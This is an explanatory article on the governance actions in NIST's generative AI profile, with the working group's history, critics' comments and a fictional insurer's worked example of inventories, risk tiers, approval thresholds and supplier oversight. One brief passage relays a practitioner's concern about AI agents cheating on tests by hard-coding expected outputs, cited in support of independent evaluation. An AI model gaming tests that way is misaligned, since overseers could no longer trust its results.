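# The Governance Recommendations of NIST's Generative AI Public Working Group

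## The working group and how its governance input became suggested actions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurements, tools and technical standards. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use artificial intelligence. Five months later it set up a public working group and asked volunteers to help adapt the framework to generative AI, the class of models that produce text, images, audio, video or code. The main product of that effort is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), also known as NIST AI 600-1 or the profile.

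NIST limited the group to four subjects, one of which was governance. Here, governance means the policies, roles, working culture and supplier oversight through which an organization keeps control of its AI. The profile summarizes the group's input on governance in Appendix A and also draws on it for a list of suggested actions. Organizations can choose whether to follow either.

### The framework and the parts of a suggested action

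The AI RMF has four functions. GOVERN covers an organization's policies, roles, culture and supplier oversight. MAP covers a system's context and the risks it might pose, MEASURE covers testing and assessment, and MANAGE covers the response to the risks found. NIST treats GOVERN as applying to every stage of an organization's risk management, while an organization can apply the other three functions to one system at one stage of its life. Each function has categories, which are divided into numbered subcategories. A subcategory describes an outcome but not how to reach it. For instance, the outcome in GOVERN 1.6 is that an organization has mechanisms to inventory its AI systems and gives those mechanisms resources in line with its risk priorities.

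A profile applies the functions and subcategories to a particular setting or technology. The generative AI profile is cross-sectoral, so the same text serves a hospital, a bank and a software company. NIST describes 12 risks in the profile that generative AI creates or worsens. They range from confabulation (false output stated with confidence) to problems in the value chain (the data, models, software and services that different suppliers contribute to one system). Tables of suggested actions follow, each covering one subcategory.

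GV-1.6-002 is a typical action. GV stands for GOVERN (the other prefixes are MP, MS and MG), 1.6 is the subcategory, and 002 marks the second action in that subcategory's table. In this action, NIST suggests that an organization define in its policies any exemptions from the AI inventory for generative AI embedded in application software. The risk tag beside the text, "Value Chain and Component Integration", links the action to one of the 12 risks. A line below the table lists AI actor tasks, here "Governance and Oversight", to indicate which kinds of actor the table concerns. An AI actor is any person or organization with an active role in a system's lifecycle.

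That last line applies to the whole subcategory, so a company that only deploys someone else's model cannot use it to work out which actions in the table to skip. NIST leaves that decision to the organization. The tables also have small flaws that matter to anyone who loads them into a spreadsheet. Action GV-1.4-002 has the tag "Civil Rights violations", which is not one of the 12 risks, and NIST printed one identifier as GV4.3--001.

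GOVERN has 58 suggested actions in 15 subcategories:

| Category | Subject | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1 | Policies, risk tiers, inventory, decommissioning | 20 |
| GOVERN 2 | Roles and lines of communication | 5 |
| GOVERN 3 | Human oversight of AI | 5 |
| GOVERN 4 | Safety culture, documentation, incident sharing | 9 |
| GOVERN 5 | Feedback from outside the development team | 2 |
| GOVERN 6 | Suppliers and other third parties | 17 |

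Four GOVERN subcategories of the AI RMF have no generative AI actions, including GOVERN 2.3, which covers executive leadership's responsibility for decisions about AI risk. NIST attributes such gaps to the working group's limited focus and may fill them later. In the meantime, it considers the general AI RMF and its accompanying Playbook of suggestions already applicable to generative AI, so an organization that wants advice on executive responsibility has to consult those documents.

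### Who was in the group

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the working group on 22 June 2023. NIST wanted volunteers with technical expertise from the private and public sectors, and set out three stages of work for them. First, they would give input on a generative AI profile. In the medium term, they would support NIST's work on testing and evaluation, including its part in the AI Village at the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference. Later, they would look for ways to apply generative AI to problems in health, the environment and climate change.

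People joined by submitting an online form by 9 July, which NIST also circulated by email bulletin. Participants worked in a shared online workspace and could choose whether to help with the profile. Membership passed 2,500, according to JD Supra's *The NIST Hops on the AI Bandwagon*.

For the profile, NIST limited the group to four "primary considerations": governance, content provenance (the origin and history of a piece of content), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST names nine staff leads for the group: Reva Schwartz, Martin Stanley, Kyra Yee, George Awad, Luca Belli, Harold Booth, Mat Heyman, Yooyoung Lee and Mark Pryzbocki. It does not match them to considerations, so the profile does not show who led the work on governance. NIST also thanks Schwartz and Stanley, among other staff and guest researchers, for the document as a whole.

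The group was four months old when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) of the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to have NIST develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI. NIST was already working on one. On its web page about the assignment, *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework*, NIST counted the group's work towards the assignment and planned to combine it with responses to a public request for information, so the group was from then on one of several sources for the text.

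### From a blank table to a filled one

NIST began by sending members a short concept note, which it called an initial perspective and invited them to challenge. The governance part was a table with a row for each of seven subcategories: GOVERN 1.1 (legal requirements), 1.6 (inventory), 1.7 (decommissioning), 3.2 (human oversight), 5.1 (outside feedback), 6.1 (third-party risk) and 6.2 (third-party failures). Three columns, "About", "Suggested Actions" and "Transparency and Documentation", were blank.

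Dennis McDonald published his answers row by row in *Risk Management & AI Governance* (2023). McDonald, a consultant with government contracting experience, read the seven rows as requirements in a request for proposals, where each bidder must explain how it would meet every one. For legal requirements, he proposed three kinds of proof: a statement from the organization's legal representative, a recent third-party certification, or detailed evidence of how a system would comply. He compared decommissioning to the handover of a contract from one firm to the next, and he wanted a response team in place before any third-party failure.

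McDonald also complained that it was unclear what the note meant by "lifecycle", since an organization might query a model directly or build a product on it through other software, and the risks differ. He asked, "transparency of what to whom"? He added a column on the role AI might play in each governance task, such as monitoring other AI systems, but NIST did not adopt it. The final text does include plans for third-party incidents, but contingency planning is so common that his comment may have had nothing to do with it.

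The closest thing to a public copy of the completed table is a governance table marked "DRAFT", which NIST posted among the responses to its request for information, with sticky notes by a commenter, Bich Thuy Le. Nothing on it identifies it as the working group's, but it has the concept note's three columns, all filled in, and covers the same seven subcategories plus GOVERN 1.2 (trustworthy AI in policy) and 1.3 (risk tolerance). It also contains an action on reporting powerful foundation models under the Defense Production Act, a requirement introduced by Executive Order 14110, so this version probably dates from after October 2023. At least three of its suggested actions recur almost word for word in NIST's April 2024 draft of the profile, which very likely drew directly on it.

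Le's notes offer a rare chance to compare suggestions with NIST's later text. Le objected that the higher cadence of internal audits recommended in the table could overburden staff and produce bad audits, and proposed an "appropriate" cadence instead. The April draft kept the original wording, but the action was gone by July. In another note, apparently on a phrase about "training data sources", Le recommended simply "data sources". The July text of a related action, MP-1.1-001, has "varieties of data sources". Le's note may have prompted that edit, or someone at NIST may have made it independently.

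### The April 2024 draft and its critics

NIST released the draft profile on 29 April 2024, one of four documents on which it requested comments under the executive order. According to Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, the draft covered 12 risks and more than 400 possible actions.

The trade association SIIA (2024) asked NIST to clarify the document's scope, because the draft generally used "generative AI" to mean "dual-use foundation models", the executive order's term for very large, broadly capable models. In July NIST defined the scope as generative foundation models, with dual-use models as a subcategory. A foundation model is a broadly trained model that others adapt or build on, so the wider definition includes many of the smaller models that ordinary companies deploy.

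The most detailed comments on governance came from six researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit in Oxford, writing in their own names. In *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI*, Murray, Schuett and colleagues (2024) thought the list of actions was too long to use. NIST had labeled most subcategories "foundational", which left several hundred foundational actions. They recommended sorting individual actions into core and non-core, and grading them by how mature an organization and its technology would have to be to carry them out.

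NIST shortened the list instead. An online guide, *NIST: Generative AI Profile*, gives the final number of actions as over 200, roughly half the number in the draft. GOVERN evidently lost a good deal of text, since an action that Murray and colleagues cite as GV-4.2-012 became GV-4.2-002 in a table of only three entries. NIST dropped the "foundational" label without adding a ranking, so a small organization still has to decide which of the 58 GOVERN actions to do first.

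Murray and colleagues also listed eleven governance measures that they wanted NIST to add or make more prominent. Their proposal on whistleblowers matches the final text most clearly. In April, NIST had suggested only that organizations add generative AI to existing policies, such as their whistleblower policy. Murray and colleagues replied that dedicated policies might be necessary. In July, NIST recommended mechanisms to protect people who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law or a specific and well-evidenced danger to the public (GV-2.1-005).

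They got perhaps half of what they asked for on thresholds. They wanted developers to specify what level of model capability would make them pause and what level of risk they would refuse to accept. NIST moved its existing action on go/no-go thresholds from GOVERN 4.3, which deals with testing and information sharing, to GOVERN 1.3, which deals with risk tolerance and is a better fit. The July text also has an action on planning to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007). Organizations still decide entirely for themselves where to set the thresholds.

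They had also proposed new offices and bodies: a board committee on AI risk that meets at least quarterly, a chief risk officer with no responsibility for product development, a central risk function, and an internal audit function that reports to the board. None of these is in the GOVERN actions of July 2024. The closest action is GV-4.1-003, which lists senior leadership, legal and compliance as examples of oversight functions.

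New text was rejected, and earlier text was also weakened. The table that Le annotated had proposed policies to empower "accountable executives", along with independent reporting lines for people who audit and validate models, and had mentioned board oversight. The corresponding passage in Appendix A mentions only "greater management oversight".

NIST also replaced the word "audit". The annotated table recommended independent audits or assessments of generative AI systems, audit rights in supplier contracts and ongoing audits of third-party risk. The April draft still had "independent external audits". In July NIST wrote "evaluations" or "monitoring" in the corresponding places, and none of the 58 GOVERN actions uses the word "audit". NIST gave no reason. The change matters in practice because an audit normally implies an independent party and a standard to check against, while an organization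 can call almost any structured test an evaluation.

### Appendix A.1 and what became of it

Appendix A.1 is headed "Governance", but its numbering also places the other three considerations under that heading. The governance material itself is in A.1.1 to A.1.3. There, NIST starts from the position that organizations can govern generative AI with tools they already have. They may keep their existing risk tiers, which determine how much review a system gets, or revise them where generative AI poses new problems.

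The case for revising them is that people understand the risks and long-term performance of generative AI less well than those of other AI, and act on its output in widely differing ways. Generative AI also serves many purposes, from code review to chat, so more kinds of people interact with it. NIST concludes that it may call for more human review, tracking and documentation, and management attention. NIST then lists 25 governance tools that organizations already apply to other AI, including impact assessments, change-management controls, data retention, incident response and whistleblower protections. Of these, 23 were already in the annotated table, some in slightly different words. The two additions are secure software development practices and tools for detecting and labeling synthetic content.

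The passage on third parties covers models, systems and data an organization obtains from outside, whether open-source or proprietary. NIST points to greater risks to intellectual property, privacy and security, and suggests that controls might differ between foundation models, fine-tuned models and tools embedded in other software. It also names some standard ways to manage suppliers, including service level agreements (SLAs), which are contract terms that set measurable duties such as response times; software bills of materials, which list the components of a piece of software; and attestation reports, in which an independent accountant reports on a supplier's controls.

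Only some of these items have their own action in the GOVERN tables. In the table below, "background" means the "About" column of the draft that Le annotated.

| Item in Appendix A.1 | Place in the annotated draft | GOVERN action in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protections | Background to 1.2; actions under 5.1 | GV-2.1-005 |
| Service level agreements | Background to 6.1; actions under 6.2 | GV-6.1-004, GV-6.2-007 |
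| Decommissioning | Background to 1.2; actions under 1.7 | GV-1.7-002 |
| Auditing and assessment | Background to 1.2; actions under 1.3, 3.2 and 6.1 | GV-3.2-001, GV-4.1-002 (as "evaluations") |
| Discouraging anonymous use | Background to 1.2; actions under 3.2 | None |
| Opt-outs | Background to 1.2; actions under 6.1 | None |
| Software bills of materials | Background to 6.1 only | None |
| Attestation reports | Background to 6.1 only | None |

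A match between a consideration in the appendix and a suggested action is weak evidence that a member of the group proposed the action. NIST describes the considerations as themes that emerged from the consultation and "inform" the actions, but it does not attribute any action to a contributor. Several actions may instead have come from the general Playbook, where NIST had already suggested whistleblower policies, change management and tested incident response plans for all kinds of AI. Readers cannot tell even from the annotated draft whether members or staff wrote a given line.

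The draft helps explain the gaps. Much of its background column became the prose of Appendix A.1, while its actions column supplied material for the tables. Software bills of materials and attestation reports were only in the background column, so they appear only in the appendix. Anonymous use was in both columns. It was one of 13 matters for which the draft suggested adjusting people's roles, and NIST cut that list to five in GV-3.2-002.

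NIST softened the language between the annotated draft and the appendix. In the draft, organizations "should" apply standard controls to third-party AI, and the examples included background checks and lists of sanctioned entities. In the appendix, they "can" apply such controls, and those two examples are gone. The GOVERN 6 tables don't suggest asking a supplier for a list of components or an accountant's report; those suggestions are in Appendix A.1.3.

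## Setting internal policy and accountability

NIST lists 41 suggested actions under GOVERN 1 to 5, numbered by subcategory, but few organizations would want to carry them out in that order. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) describes its actions as neither a checklist nor necessarily an ordered set of steps. An organization can therefore start with the decisions that others depend on. For instance, it has to know that a system exists before it can assign the system a risk tier. The table below lists all 41 actions in a workable order.

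| Stage | Main decision | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which systems can stay off the list | GV-1.6-001 to 003 |
| Risk tiers | How much review each system gets | GV-1.1-001; GV-1.3-001, 004, 005 and 006; GV-4.2-002 and 003 |
| Approval and halting | What a system must achieve, and who can stop it | GV-1.2-002; GV-1.3-002, 003 and 007 |
| Acceptable use | What staff, users and the system may do | GV-1.4-001 and 002; GV-3.2-003; GV-4.2-001 |
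| Roles and incidents | Who responds, and whom they tell | GV-1.5-001 and 002; GV-2.1-001 to 005; GV-4.3-002 and 003 |
| Evaluation and oversight | How independent the checks are | GV-3.2-001, 002 and 005; GV-4.1-001 to 003 |
| Outside feedback | Whom to ask, and how | GV-3.2-004; GV-5.1-001 and 002 |
| Decommissioning | How to retire a system | GV-1.7-001 and 002 |
| Records and provenance | What to keep | GV-1.2-001; GV-1.5-003; GV-4.3-001 |

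A fictional insurer wants to offer its customers a chatbot that would use a supplier's model to answer questions such as whether a home policy covers a burst pipe. The insurer's figures and decisions below are also fictional.

### Inventory and risk tiers

The insurer starts by listing its generative AI systems (GV-1.6-001). For each entry, NIST suggests considering the underlying foundation model and its version, the origin of the data, known faults, the people who oversee the system, and any special rights in the material it uses (GV-1.6-003). The version is easy to leave out but may be the most useful item later, because a test result applies only to the version tested.

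The main choice is which AI features embedded in other software to exempt from the inventory (GV-1.6-002). A broad exemption keeps the inventory short enough to maintain by leaving out minor features, such as autocomplete in a word processor. But a supplier can add or change such a feature in a routine update, and staff may then enter customer data into a feature nobody has assessed. The insurer could exempt features by what they do instead of by product, leaving a feature out if it handles no customer data and no decision about a customer depends on it.

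The inventory has failed if an incident involves a system missing from it. Unrecorded use by staff is an earlier sign of failure. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, and an engineering lead at a retail bank told them that employees copied AI-generated content into their work with no trace of its origin. An inventory compiled from purchase records would not include this kind of use.

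The next step is to give each system a risk tier. NIST lists nine factors for this in GV-1.3-001, including malicious use, new security vulnerabilities, harm to fundamental rights, untruthful output, unreliable decisions, uneven effects on different groups, and psychological effects such as emotional entanglement. It does not suggest how many tiers to have or how to weigh the factors. If the worst factor sets the tier, low scores on the others cannot offset a grave risk, but most customer-facing systems will land in the top tier. Adding up the scores spreads systems more evenly across the tiers, but can put a system with only one very serious flaw in a middle tier.

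The insurer sets each system's tier by its worst risk factor. It puts the chatbot in the highest of three tiers because a customer who gets a wrong answer might go without cover. The same model gets the lowest tier when employees use it to draft internal announcements. If almost every system ends up in one tier, or a system keeps its tier when its users change from staff to customers, the scheme is not separating systems by risk.

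NIST suggests several smaller actions to support this step, including checking the applicable law (GV-1.1-001), involving the relevant AI actors in identifying risks (GV-4.2-002) and documenting the effects of additions such as third-party plugins (GV-4.2-003). It also suggests keeping an updated hierarchy of risks (GV-1.3-005) and reconsidering how much risk the organization will tolerate (GV-1.3-006).

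### The approval test and the plan to halt

In GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests setting minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and reviewing them as part of go/no-go decisions on deployment. A numeric threshold is hard to dispute afterwards, but it covers only what someone thought to measure. Reviewers' overall judgment can catch unexpected problems, though it is easier to sway when a launch date is close. For a high-risk system, an organization would probably want to use both thresholds and reviewers' judgment.

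Before any testing, the insurer requires that at most 2% of the chatbot's answers be unsupported by the policy documents. Reviewers who did not build the chatbot then check its answers to 1,000 questions drawn at random from past customer enquiries and find 31 unsupported answers, or 3.1%.

A different 1,000 questions would have given a slightly different count, so the insurer also calculates a 95% confidence interval. It uses Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, where *p* is the observed rate (0.031), *n* the number of cases (1,000) and *z* is 1.96:

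(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The interval is 2.2% to 4.4%. Because all of it is above 2%, an unlucky draw of questions does not convincingly explain the result, and the decision is no-go.

The decision would have been harder with 20 unsupported answers, because the observed rate would be exactly 2% but the interval would run from 1.3% to 3.1%. If the insurer approves any observed rate up to 2%, it will sometimes launch a chatbot whose true rate is well above that. If it requires the top of the interval to be below 2%, the chatbot can have at most 11 unsupported answers in 1,000, and some acceptable chatbots will fail. A larger test would narrow the interval but take more of the reviewers' time. For a top-tier system, the stricter rule seems worth using even though it fails some acceptable chatbots, and the insurer should choose between the two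 rules before it sees any results.

The executive responsible for customer service signs the refusal, and the head of compliance adds a written opinion. They record:

- the versions of the model and its instructions
- the source of the questions, and the definition of "unsupported"
- the reviewers' names, the count and the interval
- the threshold and the date on which the insurer set it
- the decision, the reasons for it and the conditions for a retest

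The developers can repair the chatbot and test it again, but with new questions, because they could tune it to the old ones. Even a pass would leave some doubt, because the interval only accounts for chance in the sampling and doesn't cover reviewers' mistakes or changes in what customers ask after launch. Fairly clear warning signs in an approval process are that nobody has ever refused a system or that thresholds tend to change just after a failed test.

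The insurer also needs a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk (GV-1.3-007) and a way to deactivate it (GV-1.7-001). The main question is who may use them. A duty manager can act within minutes but may overreact. Executives will weigh the decision more carefully, but the chatbot might mislead customers all weekend before they act. The insurer therefore lets the duty manager switch the chatbot off, but only the responsible executive can switch it back on.

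Two cases collected by Bosch and colleagues show what such a plan has to deal with. A consultant on underwater vehicles recalled engineers extending a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. The fail-safe worked, but the engineers had skipped the approval step that should have come first. In the other case, a defence company's own test attack made its system "talk about puppies instead of ships", and the only remedy its architect could offer was a full reset, which erased everything the system had learned. A halt plan therefore has to cover recovery as well. A rehearsal will usually expose weaknesses in the plan, such as nobody knowing who has access to the switch, or telephone lines that can't take the extra calls.

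Two other actions in this group matter mainly to developers. NIST suggests evaluating risk-relevant capabilities before and after deployment (GV-1.2-002). It also suggests that organizations plan tests for misuse involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons before they develop a highly capable model (GV-1.3-003).

### Acceptable use

An acceptable-use policy needs rules for both people and the system. NIST suggests a transparent policy on illegal uses (GV-1.4-002), terms of use (GV-4.2-001) and criteria for the queries an application should refuse (GV-3.2-003). It also suggests mechanisms to prevent a system from generating child sexual abuse material, intimate images of adults without their consent, or other illegal content (GV-1.4-001).

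The insurer can give its staff a list of either forbidden or permitted uses. A list of forbidden uses leaves room to experiment but will not cover uses the insurer did not foresee. A list of permitted uses avoids that problem, but if approvals are slow, employees may switch to personal accounts, which will not appear in any inventory.

The insurer configures the chatbot to refuse to decide claims or give medical advice. If it refuses too much, customers with ordinary questions have to phone, and if it refuses too little, it gives kinds of answers that nobody tested. Reading a monthly sample of refused and answered questions would reveal both problems. NIST also suggests asking stakeholder communities which uses they consider unacceptable (GV-1.3-004). Policyholders might raise uses the insurer had not considered, such as setting premiums from chat transcripts.

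### Incidents and whistleblowers

Someone has to be responsible for monitoring incidents (GV-1.5-001). NIST suggests matching the response team to the type of incident (GV-2.1-002), checking the team's skills and training (GV-2.1-003), and involving national security professionals where a system may pose national security risks (GV-2.1-004). GV-4.3-002 lists nine possible fields for an incident report, including the reporter, date, description and impacts. The insurer adds severity, model version and corrective action, which are not on the list.

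Deciding whom to tell is harder. In GV-2.1-001, NIST suggests communicating incidents and performance to AI actors and to people whom the system may affect, and it names public resources such as the AI Incident Database. NIST acknowledges in the profile's appendix that no formal reporting channels existed in 2024 and that the public databases had ad hoc criteria for what to track. Publication helps other organizations avoid the same fault, but it can also reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it and may prompt claims. Where the law leaves the choice open, the insurer could notify affected customers at once and publish an account after the repair.

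If an organization receives many complaints but logs no incidents, that suggests its staff do not know what counts as an incident. If the same fault recurs, the after-action review that NIST recommends in GV-1.5-002 probably changed nothing.

Whistleblower protection (GV-2.1-005) can depend on a narrow or a broad test. NIST's condition that a danger to the public be "empirically well-substantiated" discourages vague accusations, but the employer often holds the evidence an employee would need. In its Playbook, NIST uses looser wording and suggests protecting insiders who report "perceived serious problems" with AI systems, as quoted in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). A tester at the insurer who suspected a colleague of removing difficult questions from the approval test would have a better chance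 of protection under the Playbook's wording. Employees do not trust the internal channel if management first hears of serious concerns from a regulator or a journalist.

### Independent evaluation and oversight

In GV-3.2-001, NIST suggests independent evaluations whose type and robustness are proportional to the identified risks. A separate internal team could do them, which costs less and draws on knowledge of the system. An outside firm could also do them and would have less to fear from reporting bad news, but it would need access to data and documents. The insurer accepts a colleague's review for its lowest tier and uses a separate internal team for the middle tier and an outside evaluator for the highest.

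The test itself should also be independent. A telecoms architect told Bosch and colleagues that one AI system should generate code and another the guardrails around it, for the same reason that developers should not write the tests for their own work. Another interviewee wanted evaluators to check whether AI agents were cheating, for example by hard-coding the outputs a test expects. At the insurer, it would be a bad sign if the development team chose the test questions, or if the evaluators had never failed a system.

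GV-4.1-003 covers oversight by functions such as senior leadership, legal and compliance, from problem formulation to decommissioning. If the lawyers first see a system in the week of its launch, their oversight comes too late. These functions can advise or hold a veto. A veto lets compliance stop a launch that the business badly wants, but business managers may start to treat the risk as compliance's responsibility. The insurer gives compliance a veto on legal grounds only and leaves other risks to the responsible executive, who must answer any written objection.

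NIST's remaining suggestions here concern the quality of the work and include threat modeling (GV-3.2-005), adjusting roles for large or complex systems (GV-3.2-002), combining standardized measurement with red-teaming or outside evaluation (GV-4.1-002), and regularly updating risk measurement methods (GV-4.1-001).

### Outside feedback and decommissioning

NIST suggests allocating time and resources to outreach, feedback and recourse (GV-5.1-001), and giving users clear instructions for these processes (GV-3.2-004). The cheapest method is a feedback button, which works continuously, but a customer who receives a confidently worded wrong answer about cover will usually believe it and report nothing. Recruited users or focus groups can reveal such errors because the insurer can compare their understanding with the policy. They cost more, and NIST says organizations should follow the rules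 for research on human subjects, including informed consent and payment. The insurer uses both methods for its top tier. It also explains to customers in advance how the chatbot works, which seems to be the point of the awkwardly worded GV-5.1-002.

NIST's factors for decommissioning a system such as the chatbot include data retention, leaks after shutdown, other systems that depend on it, the use of open-source data or models, and users' emotional entanglement (GV-1.7-002). The insurer would shut down a dangerous chatbot immediately, because that ends the risk soonest. If the chatbot were sound, the insurer would phase it out to allow time to find out what else relies on it, though customers would keep receiving its answers in the meantime. The shutdown would prove incomplete if, months later, an access key still worked or a customer disputed advice whose transcript someone had deleted.

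### Missing numbers and missing subcategories

The insurer had to choose its 2% threshold itself, because NIST sets no numeric thresholds in these actions. An organization could follow GV-1.3-002 with a threshold so lenient that every system passes. With a 5% threshold, the chatbot that failed would have passed, because even the top of its interval is 4.4%.

NIST answers that the framework is voluntary, applies to every sector and "does not prescribe risk tolerance". In the AI RMF, NIST describes acceptable risk as highly dependent on context, refers organizations to existing rules in their sector, and expects them to define a reasonable tolerance where there are none. The interviews by Bosch and colleagues support this, because they include two cases that no single figure would suit. An architect of driver-assistance systems aims for failure rates of 10⁻⁸ per hour, while a company that plans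 airline crews relies on measuring outcomes and correcting mistakes.

NIST gives no advice on method, such as how large a test should be, whether to compare the threshold with the observed rate or the interval around it, and who may change a threshold after a failure. Differences between sectors are a good reason not to set one threshold for everybody, but advice on method would have worked in any sector. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where risk tolerances remain hard to specify.

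Another objection concerns the four GOVERN subcategories without generative AI actions. Their outcomes in the AI RMF are:

- **GOVERN 2.2:** staff and partners receive training in AI risk management.
- **GOVERN 2.3:** executive leadership "takes responsibility for decisions about risks" from AI development and deployment.
- **GOVERN 3.1:** a diverse team informs decisions about AI risk.
- **GOVERN 5.2:** developers or deployers regularly build feedback into the system after someone has assessed it.

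The most awkward omission is 2.3, because GV-4.1-003 gives leadership only oversight, and a person can oversee a decision without being accountable for it. The responsibility in 2.3 still formally applies, since NIST applies the general AI RMF and Playbook to generative AI too.

In practice, that helps less than it sounds. An organization that loads only the profile's tables into its compliance software will not see 2.3. The Playbook also adds little, at least in the items that Barrett and colleagues selected from it for 2.3. In these, NIST says management can declare risk tolerances, take an active part in risk management and promote a mindset of preventing harm. They don't specify who signs a particular approval. The insurer copied the four outcomes into its own list and named one executive for each top-tier system, which is more specific than anything NIST asks for.

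The wording of 3.1 may change. NIST is revising the AI RMF, and in its July 2025 AI Action Plan the White House tasked NIST with removing the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

### A version for model developers

Barrett, Newman and colleagues wrote their profile at the University of California, Berkeley, primarily for developers of large, general-purpose models. For many subcategories, they pick out the NIST actions they consider particularly valuable to such developers. They keep all seven actions under GOVERN 1.3, some in shortened form, but under GOVERN 2.1 they keep only the actions on national security professionals and whistleblowers. They drop the inventory exemptions in GV-1.6-002, probably because embedded office software is a minor concern for a company that trains models.

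They also leave out GV-3.2-001 on independent evaluations, but under GOVERN 5.1 they recommend independent auditing throughout the lifecycle, so the omission isn't an objection to outside scrutiny. NIST removed the word "auditing" from its own actions.

Their additions are more substantial. To divide work between a model's developer and the companies that build on it, they assign each task to whoever has the information or capability to do it. Within one company, they suggest three lines of defense:

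| Line | Who | Reports to |
|---|---|---|
| First | Research team, under the head of research | Chief executive |
| Second | Risk management, under the chief risk officer | Board or its risk committee |
| Third | Internal audit, under the chief audit executive | Board or its audit committee |

Murray and colleagues had asked NIST for something close to this, without success. Barrett and colleagues also provide guidance for all four subcategories that NIST left empty. For subcategory 3.1, they list the kinds of staff who should help identify misuse, from security to marketing, and suggest adding social scientists and historians where the potential impact is high.

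They go further than NIST on thresholds but leave the figures to developers. Under MAP 1.5, they recommend limits based on what both society and the company consider unacceptable risk, with a margin of safety below those limits for models that might have unknown properties. They quote NIST's statement in the AI RMF that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" where severe harms are occurring. In GV-1.3-007, NIST suggests only a plan to halt.

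The guide also ranks the work, and its baseline for every user includes only two GOVERN subcategories, 2.1 on roles and 4.2 on documenting and communicating risks. An insurer should be careful about adopting that ranking, because a company that buys its models needs some of these steps less and an inventory more.

### Governance in practice

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues asked practitioners about many of the topics in NIST's profile, but did not test the profile itself. Three research teams, based in Sweden, Italy and the United States, interviewed 18 people in March and April 2026. The interviewees worked in fields such as telecoms, defence, banking, government and enterprise software, and one worked on insurance decision systems. The teams recruited them through professional networks and recommendations, aiming for variety, and derived their categories from the transcripts with some help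 from language models. Accounts from 18 people about their own employers cannot show how common a practice is, and most of the discussion was about software engineering.

Bosch and colleagues rated governance on a five-level scale: absent, emerging, documented, enforced and adaptive. Most enterprise software companies were at the emerging or documented level. The clearest example of enforced governance was the retail bank, where company policy requires a human in the loop for every AI system. The bank's engineering lead admitted that its controls kept it from getting some of the value of AI, and called this a deliberate trade for lower risk. Sectors differed more in governance than in anything else in the study. Because regulated organizations largely inherit their rules, NIST's voluntary actions probably have most to offer unregulated companies, which have to write their own.

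Use of generative AI often came before policy, the reverse of the order in the table above. At a national digital-infrastructure body, about 94% of staff used generative AI daily while the policies were still being written. To compile an inventory, it would have to search for systems already in use. The team did have one firm rule, that the model must never receive raw personal data, and enforced it by masking the data, which works even if employees have not read the policy.

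Training was a weak point. Most interviewees described organizations that were losing expertise or not managing AI's effects on skills. Some said senior engineers became more productive with AI while junior ones struggled to check its output. This makes the gap at GOVERN 2.2 look more serious, because independent evaluation and human oversight both depend on people who can recognize a wrong answer. The nearest GOVERN action, GV-2.1-003, covers only the skills of people who respond to incidents.

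## Overseeing suppliers and the value chain

An organization that buys generative AI depends on companies it does not control. The fictional insurer, for example, gets its customer chatbot from a vendor, which builds it on a foundation model owned by another company, the developer. The insurer has a contract with the vendor but none with the developer. GOVERN 6 suggests 17 actions for dealing with such companies, ten under 6.1 on third-party risk and seven under 6.2 on third-party failures.

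### Why the value chain is a risk of its own

All software has third-party components, but NIST gives three reasons why they pose a greater risk in generative AI. The training data may be too large for people to vet. Foundation models are hard to train, so many products reuse a small number of them. Suppliers may also build generative AI into many other devices and services.

Because of this reuse, buying from two vendors may give less protection than it seems. If both vendors build on the same model, one fault or outage at the developer affects both products. NIST uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for repeated reliance on one model, which can make many organizations fail in the same way at once.

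NIST also warns that it may be difficult to attribute a problem to any one component. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her policy excludes burst pipes. The developer may have changed the model, the vendor may have changed the chatbot's instructions, or the insurer may have supplied an outdated policy document. The insurer can find out by asking the question again with the earlier version of one component at a time. This works only if someone recorded the versions and the old ones still run. A developer that has retired a model may not bring it back for one insurer's investigation.

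### Before purchase

A buyer meets the 17 actions in roughly this order:

| Stage | Main decision | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Which suppliers may handle which data | GV-6.1-001, 002, 007, 009 and 010 |
| Contract | What the vendor owes | GV-6.1-004 and 006; GV-6.2-007 |
| Use | How to notice changes and faults | GV-6.1-003, 005 and 008; GV-6.2-002 and 004 |
| Failure | How to carry on without the supplier | GV-6.2-001, 003, 005 and 006 |

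In GV-6.1-007, NIST suggests that an organization keep an inventory of every third party with access to its content, and lists of approved technologies and providers. The insurer approves each product for a particular kind of data. Approving whole companies would be quick, but a vendor approved for drafting announcements could then start to receive medical details from claims. The insurer also adds the developer to the inventory, because the vendor passes customers' questions to the developer's model.

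Due diligence (GV-6.1-009) covers intellectual property, privacy and security, including in products that contain generative AI but aren't sold as generative AI. NIST also suggests checking vendors and tools against incident or vulnerability databases. The insurer searches for the vendor, the developer and the model separately, since a report might name only one of them. A match is a reason to ask questions. Finding no match means little, since nobody has yet implemented AI incident reporting on a wide scale, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The insurer also requests a software bill of materials, which NIST mentions only in the profile's appendix.

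The other three actions at this stage are smaller. The insurer sorts content, such as claimants' photographs, by the rights that others hold in it (GV-6.1-001). It extends its acceptable-use policy to contractors and open-source tools (GV-6.1-010). Joint educational events with suppliers (GV-6.1-002) can probably wait, although the vendor could usefully teach call-center staff what the chatbot gets wrong.

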